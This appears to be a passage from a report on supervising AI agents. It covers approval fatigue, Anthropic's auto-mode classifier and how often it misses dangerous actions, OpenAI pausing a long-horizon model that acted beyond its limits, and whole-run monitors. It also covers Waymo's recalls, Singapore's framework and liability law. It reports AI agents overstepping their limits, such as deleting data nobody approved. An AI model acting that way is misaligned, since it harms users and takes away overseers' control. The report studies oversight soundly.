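People change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, is consistent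 with this interpretation. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions per message for experts at a task and five for novices, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often. However, Claude rated users' expertise partly by how precisely they gave directions, so the result may mainly show that clear instructions help.

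The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic counts them per turn. An agent that doesn't wait for approval can do more in a turn, which gives the user more to interrupt. If experienced users' turns contain 1.8 times as much work as beginners' turns, they interrupt no more often than beginners for the same amount of work. Experienced users are also unusually active. The study covers accounts opened after mid-September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time it was published had averaged about five a day. Some of them may have supervised this way from the start.

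Some of the evidence that people grow complacent when supervising agents comes from code reviews on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 reviewers of agents' code over seven months of 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their comments on the code fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews, and those whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. Over the same months, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell.

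Agents may have submitted better code by the end, which would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of its quality. They found that the submissions didn't get smaller, but the work could have become easier in other ways. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so the reviewers may have been overloaded rather than complacent.

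Wu and colleagues asked developers about their habits. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy generally approved more actions this way and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This gap remained when the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more. The developers were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the results are a rough guide to what developers actually do.

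Both readings could be right about different kinds of mistake. The developers in the survey most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%), while only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. The high rejection rate for plans fits this pattern. People seem fairly good at supervising the direction of the work but bad at catching its dangers. That may not matter much in a project with good backups, but an agent with access to a live database can destroy data while working on the right task.

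To tell the two readings apart, a company would need to know how many serious mistakes users could have stopped and how many they did stop. It could repeat the planted-command test in people's ordinary work, with their agreement and without running the command, and follow the same users from their tenth session to their 750th. If their supervision becomes better aimed, they should catch at least as many dangerous actions as before while approving routine ones automatically, whereas if they become complacent, they will catch fewer. Recording when users interrupt would also help, since stopping an agent just before it deletes a folder is far more useful than stopping it afterwards. For code, researchers could count the faults later found in work each reviewer approved.

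### Letting software approve the actions

Anthropic has meanwhile handed most approvals to another model. In "auto mode", a classifier checks actions that could do real damage before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval.

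According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode began in March as a preview on one subscription plan and opened to all users in July. In August it became the default for new sessions on most plans. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permission checks switched off, so without auto mode, many users would likely have worked with no checks.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. A person clicking through hundreds of requests adds very little as a second check.

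The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic logs cases where agents went beyond what its employees wanted, and it built a test from 52 of these actions. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work might not cover deleting its history. In a separate test of 10,000 ordinary actions, the classifier blocked only 0.4% by mistake.

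Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and their choice may have depended on the task.

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the automatic check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This fits its results, because someone who gets two requests a day can read them properly. The kettle firm's owner could leave ordinary refunds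 to an automatic check and personally review only those above £100.

### OpenAI takes a model away from its staff

OpenAI built a model to work by itself for very long periods. In May 2026, the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. OpenAI gave a limited group inside the company access to the model and monitored its behaviour. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model sometimes acted outside the limits set for it while pursuing its assigned goals. OpenAI's tests before release had not revealed this behaviour, so the company paused access.

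Tests designed for shorter tasks can miss such failures. Earlier models usually gave up when they met an obstacle, but this one kept trying, and a test that lasts a few minutes can't show what a model does after hours of work.

OpenAI could pause its model fairly easily because few people had it and their work presumably didn't depend on it. An agent that runs part of a business is harder to stop. If the kettle firm's owner switched hers off for two weeks, about 210 customers would be waiting for an answer, unless she had kept someone who could handle refunds. The San Francisco shop had no such fallback when Luna went offline. Anyone who plans to pause an agent therefore needs to decide beforehand who will do its work.

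### What changed before the model came back

OpenAI first turned the failures it had seen into tests. Real incidents have an advantage over invented ones because they come from the jobs people give the model and last as long as those jobs do. The company found that when a model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in use.

Tests of this kind, like the checks added to the WhatsApp assistant after its failures, cover only what has already gone wrong. OpenAI's replay has the same weakness. The company put the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low in severity. The replay shows that the safeguards work on known problems, but the original trouble was that the model did something nobody had thought to test, so continued monitoring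 has to catch problems the tests don't cover.

OpenAI also trained its models to remember instructions, after finding that they got worse at this as a run went on. The training kept them acting within the user's wishes for longer. It might have helped Luna keep to its handbook, but not if a summary had already left out the rule.

The third change was a monitor that checks the whole run so far instead of one action at a time. At the kettle firm, such a monitor could detect that the replacement, the store credit and the refund all went to the same customer. When OpenAI's monitor detects signs that the model is going past a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue.

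A person still makes the decision, but gets far fewer requests and has a reason to read each one. This works only while false alarms are rare. If most alerts are mistaken, as they would be for the monitor on the kettle firm's refunds, users may soon press "continue" as automatically as Claude Code's users approve commands. OpenAI designed its first version to be cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. It hasn't published how many alerts were false, so outsiders can't tell how close its users are to dismissing alerts automatically.

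Finally, OpenAI gave users a better view of long sessions, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers said they log or audit what their agents do, while 56% said they inspect the changes to the code. But those changes may not show actions such as sending a file elsewhere. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also supervised their agents before a run, while setting them up and planning the work, when mistakes take much less time to correct.

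OpenAI restored limited access after making these changes. By July 20, several weeks later, it had not observed the model seriously getting around the safeguards again. A few weeks of limited use can't rule out rare failures, which is a good reason to keep access limited.

OpenAI paused work again the next month, for a different reason. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had rated an unreleased model's cybersecurity risk as "Critical", a level at which its existing policy required it to stop development while it worked out further safeguards. The earlier pause followed failures that the company hadn't foreseen and so couldn't have set a threshold for. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

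### Companies reporting on their own products

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and fewer interruptions make the product more attractive, so the company had a commercial reason to find that manual approval works badly. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code submissions. OpenAI chose which failures to describe, judged their severity and decided by itself when the model was safe enough to return.

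This doesn't make their findings wrong. OpenAI voluntarily published an account of its model's misbehaviour, and Anthropic reported its classifier's 17% miss rate along with its successes. Independent studies of approval fatigue by Yu and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues support the same conclusion, but neither measured how many dangerous actions people miss, so the only figure for that still comes from Anthropic.

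Outside researchers can rarely check such figures because the companies hold the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that AI developers' analyses often answer the developers' own questions. In Anthropic's pilot, three outside groups designed studies of how people use Claude, but the company still collected the data. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They could usefully start by measuring how many bad runs the monitor catches and how many good ones it stops.

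## Waymo's driverless taxis: a long record under regulators

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities, and outsiders can check far more of its record than of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Federal rules require the company to report its crashes, and it voluntarily publishes how far its cars have driven. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

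Like an AI agent, a Waymo car chooses a series of actions to reach a goal, but its job is much narrower. It carries people along roads the company has approved, using sensors and software built for driving. Passengers pick a destination but can't give the car open-ended instructions. Nobody can use forged minutes to persuade it to break a rule, whereas the kettle firm's agent has to interpret whatever customers write. Waymo's crash rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a language-model agent will fail. The case is more useful for showing how much evidence a claim of reliability needs and what regulators can do when a fault recurs.

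### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo calculates that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. The count includes every crash that injured anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, whoever was at fault.

Waymo's rate comes from the crash reports it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The company's researchers estimate the human rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its taxis run. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because busy streets have more crashes. They then raise the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that last step, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would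 be 74% instead of 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, got almost the same result by removing trivial crashes from Waymo's total, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total as Waymo's researchers had. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents that operators of self-driving cars had reported between 2021 and 2024. They excluded about a quarter, such as those in which a person was driving or the car had only run over debris. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each remaining incident, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of them.

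| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The rates differ by a factor of more than two, but the ratio between Waymo and human drivers hardly changes. Teoh and colleagues found a smaller reduction of 68% for all police-reportable crashes, including those without injuries.

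The results for single cities depend more on the method. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, based on a human rate of 6.71. Teoh and colleagues' human rate for the wider San Francisco area is 1.27, or about 1.9 with Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Compared with the corrected rate, Waymo's reduction would be roughly 64%. Giving more weight to busy districts is reasonable, since taxis spend much of their time there, but it changes the result substantially.

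Waymo has an interest in the result and is the only source for its mileage, which the institute's researchers also had to use. But the company would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as that of human drivers. Peer-reviewed journals have published its methods, and anyone can download the data.

A more realistic concern is what the comparison includes. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't count such vehicles either. If a Waymo stops abruptly and two cars behind it hit only each other, the crash is left out of Waymo's count. Waymo's cars also often drive empty, so fewer people can get hurt. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting. Empty cars can't explain the whole gap, though, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle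 also fell by 82%, and a Waymo's airbags work whether or not anyone is inside.

The average for human drivers includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that a driverless car can beat this average without being safe, since a sober and attentive driver would beat it too.

### The rule of three

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because they are so rare that its cars haven't driven far enough to give a statistically meaningful one.

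Suppose the event has a chance p of happening in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without it is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, we look for the value of p at which a record that clean would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and:

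p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If nothing has gone wrong in n trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. The kettle firm's owner needs 300 correct refunds in a row to show an error rate below 1% because 3/300 is 1%.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driving. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, the cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

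Waymo has now driven almost that far, but the distance alone doesn't show how its death rate compares with the American average. The calculation works only if nobody has died, and Waymo's published figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The American average also includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million or so driverless miles. By the rule of three, the true rate of fatal crashes could still have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's record is encouraging, but at that rate human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of matching it.

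Measuring a death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data on roughly 96 deaths.

Suppose a company wants to show that its office agent causes a serious loss, such as a deleted database, in fewer than one task in 10,000. It needs 30,000 tasks without a loss. At 450 refunds a month, the kettle firm would take more than five and a half years to reach that number, while a company whose agents do 1,000 tasks a day would take a month. A single loss would raise the requirement to about 47,000 tasks. Someone also has to check the tasks for losses, since an unnoticed failure would be counted as a success.

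### When the old record stops counting

A clean record is evidence about the system that produced it. Suppose the office agent completes 20,000 tasks without a loss, its developer replaces the model, and the new version completes another 10,000, also without a loss. The developer can claim a loss rate below one in 10,000 only if it assumes that the new model is no worse than the old one. If it counts only the new model's tasks, it can claim only a rate below three in 10,000.

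Waymo faces this problem with every software release. Its 82% figure pools all releases because splitting the miles by version would leave too few to compare. Before a release, the company relies instead on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The pooled record gives some support to the assumption that updates help. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, although there were only 16 such crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024.

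A long record is also weaker evidence when conditions change. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo that came to a flooded, impassable stretch of a 40 mph road on April 20, 2026, and the company issued a recall. Millions of miles on dry streets couldn't show how the car would handle deep water. Similarly, 30,000 ordinary refunds provide little evidence of how an agent will handle its first week of gift-card orders.

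The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake. Seven Waymos drove into freeway roadworks on one day in May. A company running a thousand copies of one agent should expect its errors to come in batches, so a month without errors may mean only that the situation that triggers them hasn't come up yet.

### The closed freeway lanes

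Waymo began driving on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The following spring, its cars began entering lanes that road crews had closed.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) includes Waymo's own account of 13 cases in which its cars entered construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix passed signs for closed ramps and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how the cars received information about closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard.

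Waymo restricted freeway driving again and started updating the software on June 16. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on June 25, and within days all 3,871 affected cars had the update.

The fix did not end the closed-lane incidents. Waymo counted eight more between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder, and a video of it spread widely. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no injuries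 or collisions.

On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. By November 17, Waymo had also stopped freeway trips in its other markets. It had previously allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The California ban was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in the state that year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

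Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before it filed. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. As of November 30, Waymo was still working on a fix for that fault and keeping its cars off freeways, though they continued to drive on city streets.

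The ban doesn't conflict with the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Even if it had included them, a car that drives past a road crew without hitting anyone doesn't appear in crash statistics, so cars can repeatedly drive dangerously without raising the crash rate until one of them hits someone.

It is harder to say whether the ban was proportionate. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, as they are on city streets, the ban could cause injuries by moving passengers into cars driven by people. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to make that comparison, so nobody can show that this is happening. The 11 autumn incidents also can't be turned into a failure rate without a count of the closures the cars passed correctly. But the DMV did know that Waymo had announced a fix in June and that its cars were still driving into construction zones in November.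 Road workers hadn't chosen to take the risk and had only cones to protect them. It seems reasonable to ban the cars from freeways until Waymo can show that they recognise those cones.

### Permits

Companies need a permit from the DMV to test driverless cars in California, and another to offer rides to the public. The DMV added the freeway restriction to both of Waymo's permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). It could do this without proving in court that a crash was likely or shutting down the whole service. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The permits apply only in California, and the pause in the other markets was Waymo's own decision.

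The closest equivalent for a software agent is the set of permissions its owner gives it. The kettle firm's owner could take away the agent's power to pay refunds and still let it look up orders. But she may not know about a fault that is costing her customers money, or may prefer to ignore it. Most office agents need no public permit, so no regulator can restrict what they do as the DMV restricted where Waymo's cars may drive. An owner also doesn't usually have to show that a fault is gone before restoring the agent's access, although she could adopt that rule herself, along with the minimum reliability scores that the Princeton researchers propose.

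### Mandatory crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which a car's automation was running within 30 seconds of the impact. These crashes therefore enter the record even if no victim complains and no journalist takes an interest, whereas the record of an AI agent deleting a database depends on one or the other.

NHTSA's reporting rules at first covered any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. From June 16, 2025, NHTSA set a minimum level of damage, so counts of minor crashes before and after that date aren't comparable. Waymo (2025) notes the change alongside its data. Companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or an inflated airbag, so the 82% comparison can span both periods.

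The biggest gap is that companies don't have to report their mileage. Waymo volunteers it but its competitors don't, so nobody can calculate how often the competitors' cars crash, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. The reports are also messy. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records of only 977 incidents, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions.

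Software agents have no general equivalent, though some AI laws now require reports of certain serious incidents. A reporting rule for agents would be far more useful if it also required reporting how many tasks the agents had done.

### Recalls

A recall obliges a manufacturer to tell NHTSA about a safety defect and correct it. Waymo corrects defects by updating its software or limiting where its cars may go. It owns all its cars, so it has no customers to notify and nobody has to visit a garage. The main benefit to outsiders is the public record. Waymo's July 2 report on the spring's closed-lane incidents gives their dates, the number of cars, the cause and the date freeway trips resumed, so anyone can see that the fault came back.

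NHTSA can also investigate whether a recall worked. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo said every car had the corrected software by November 17 that year. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry because most of the reported incidents had happened after November 17, 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Some buses were therefore still at risk after the fix, though it may still have helped, since Waymo's cars kept adding miles.

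Software companies can already carry out the technical part of a recall. A developer that hosts its own model can update it for every customer at once, and Railway added its 48-hour delay for all programs that delete volumes. But these companies generally don't have to describe the fault, say how many customers it affected or face an inquiry if it returns. A single update would also do less for office agents than for taxis, because Waymo's cars do the same job with much the same equipment, while thousands of firms connect one model to different tools. A change that helps the kettle firm could break something for a car rental company.

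### Remote assistance

When a Waymo car meets a confusing situation, it can contact a person, who gives it information about its surroundings while the car's own software keeps driving. Waymo says an independent audit found that this programme follows the industry's best practices. Outsiders can't tell from the federal crash data how much help the cars get, because one category covers both giving advice and operating the controls remotely.

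Remote assistance closely resembles the questions that Claude Code, a software agent, asks its user. It has the same weakness, because a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone has no reason to call for help. As part of its June fix, Waymo made more remote assistance available to cars that had already entered a construction zone. That can help a car get out, but only once it is already among the road crew.

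## Singapore's framework for AI agents and the law elsewhere

Singapore's government launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on January 22, 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework gives guidance to companies that use AI agents. It is voluntary, unlike the permits California requires for driverless taxis. But companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they build or buy them, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

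### What Singapore recommends

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that wrote the framework, revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's current text, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), has four parts, under which companies should limit the risks before they start, make particular people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and give its users the information and training they need.

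A company should begin by asking whether the job suits an agent. IMDA's example is Dayos, a software company that sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It proposes fixes for another 30%, which an engineer must approve, and does not handle the riskiest 10%.

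IMDA prefers to build limits into the software, like the kettle firm's cap on refunds, rather than write them into an agent's instructions.

### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose the kettle firm's owner follows the framework when she assigns a second agent to pay suppliers. About 80 invoices arrive by email each month, averaging £750, or £60,000 in total. The agent matches each one to an order and a delivery record, then pays it. It could pay an invoice twice, pay for kettles that never arrived, or act on a false email about a change to a supplier's bank details.

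Under least privilege, the agent may read invoices, orders and delivery records and pay suppliers on an approved list. It doesn't need to add suppliers or change bank details, so the owner sets the payment system to reject attempts to do either. IMDA describes a similar arrangement at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that limits which records the agent may use and how much it may pay in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, and the agent never receives salary or bank details.

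If the kettle firm set its monthly limit 5% above the expected total, the agent could pay out up to £63,000 a month. The limit would stop the agent from emptying the account, but four duplicate payments of £750 could still go through. The owner would also need a program that rejects any invoice with the same number as one already paid.

IMDA wants each agent to have its own identity, linked to a person or department responsible for it, and a central record of every agent and its permissions. The payment agent would have its own login, separate from the owner's, and the bank's records would show whether the agent or the owner had made a payment. IMDA also says an agent's authority should expire and should never exceed that of the person who granted it. This advice would have ruled out the long-lived token that PocketOS's agent used, which Crane had created for a different job. IMDA accepts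 that today's identity systems do not handle agents well when they act for several people or create further agents.

The advice on human approval is less clear. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, but it also describes systems where a person approves only payments above a threshold, without suggesting an amount. The kettle firm's owner could approve all 80 payments, about four each working day, whereas a company with 8,000 would have to choose a threshold. If nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA recommends blocking it. A supplier might then be paid late while the owner is on holiday, but that usually costs less than paying the wrong company.

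People who approve many requests stop reading them closely, so IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change an agent's actions and how fast they respond. But approvers also reject few actions when the agent is good. If the payment agent is right 99% of the time, even a careful owner will reject nothing in about 45% of months. She would learn more from a planted test like Anthropic's, such as having her accountant occasionally slip a false invoice into the queue.

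Before using the agent, the owner should test whether it completes the work, follows the firm's policies, uses its tools correctly and handles faults. IMDA recommends testing the whole sequence of steps, repeatedly and in realistic conditions. She could use old invoices with known answers and add some duplicates and false changes to bank details. But IMDA doesn't specify how many tests to run or what counts as a pass, so a firm that tried ten invoices and one that tried 3,000 could both say they had followed the advice.

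Reading the agent's work step by step can also reveal problems that a passing score would miss. In a trial by Google and three Singapore government agencies, an agent that filled in applications for social assistance often included personal details the forms didn't need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use all the information it had received.

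IMDA also recommends staged deployment, starting with experienced users, trusted tools or lower-risk systems. GovTech, the government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies. The kettle firm's agent might spend a month preparing payments for the owner to make herself. It might then pay only the electricity company and the courier, and later everyone else. The framework has no rule for deciding when an agent is ready for the next stage.

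Once the agent is running, the firm should log its actions, keep the logs where nobody can delete them, and set up alerts that can stop the agent. A change of model or tools should prompt a new review. Singapore's central bank and financial companies have proposed a more specific control for payments, in which software checks and records each action before the agent carries it out. Companies have already tried it, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Suppliers should know when they are dealing with an agent and have a person to contact, and staff should still know how to pay invoices by hand.

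| Recommendation | How an auditor could check it | What remains vague |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum access | Attempt a forbidden payment | How much access the job needs |
| Own identity and a responsible person | Compare bank and company records | Agents that act for several people |
| Approval of risky actions | Attempt a payment without approval | The amount above which approval is necessary |
| Effective human oversight | Add false invoices to the queue | The share a person should catch |
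| Testing before use | Read the test records | The number of tests and the pass mark |
| Staged deployment | Compare permissions on different dates | When to move to the next stage |
| Monitoring | Trigger an alert and inspect the log | How quickly someone must respond |

Some vagueness is unavoidable in a framework meant for both hospitals and retailers, but most of the framework's gaps concern how well a safeguard has to work. A firm could adopt every recommendation and still have an agent that pays one invoice in 20 incorrectly.

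### When an agent is high-risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act is binding and has no separate category for agents. Its strictest rules depend on what a system is for. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, managing workers, judging people's creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. The Act makes exceptions for minor tasks, such as tidying data for a person who makes the decision.

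An agent that pays company invoices would probably not be high-risk, however much money it handled, but Mona, which chose staff for the café in Stockholm, probably would be. If Mona's operator adapted a general-purpose model to hire people, the operator could also take on the legal duties of a provider, the company that supplies a high-risk system.

A provider must design a high-risk system to record events automatically, and both the provider and the company using it must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. People overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The provider must monitor the system's performance after release and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them and sooner for deaths or major disruption to infrastructure. Serious incidents include deaths,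 serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

These duties are more specific than IMDA's advice. An inspector can check whether a stop button works, but the Act, like IMDA's advice, doesn't set the share of bad decisions that an overseer has to catch. These rules probably wouldn't have required a report of the PocketOS deletion, because coding isn't on the high-risk list.

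The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Since August 2026, companies have had to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, on which many agents run, already have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.

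### Standards and bills in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal law for AI agents. The standards agency NIST is working on voluntary standards. Early in 2026, NIST's AI centre asked for evidence on how to secure agents and began an initiative on agent standards, and its cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how agents should identify themselves and receive permission to act. A bank or an insurer could still insist on the resulting standards.

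California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But these laws apply to the most powerful models and their developers, so they wouldn't require the kettle firm to report a misdirected payment.

Three bills in Congress also focus on developers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to verify models and has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for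 unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticise its timing. The government's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If agents' time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time.

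Narrower proposals deal with agents directly. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want the companies that develop and operate agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

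The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules. For that to work, courts need a clear basis for deciding who is responsible, but legal experts doubt that existing law covers agents that act against their users' wishes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

### Who pays for a mistake?

The clearest early ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, it suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay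 C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies at least as well to agents. A customer who deals with a company doesn't choose its software and can't supervise it. California has since barred a similar defence. Under a statute in force from January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

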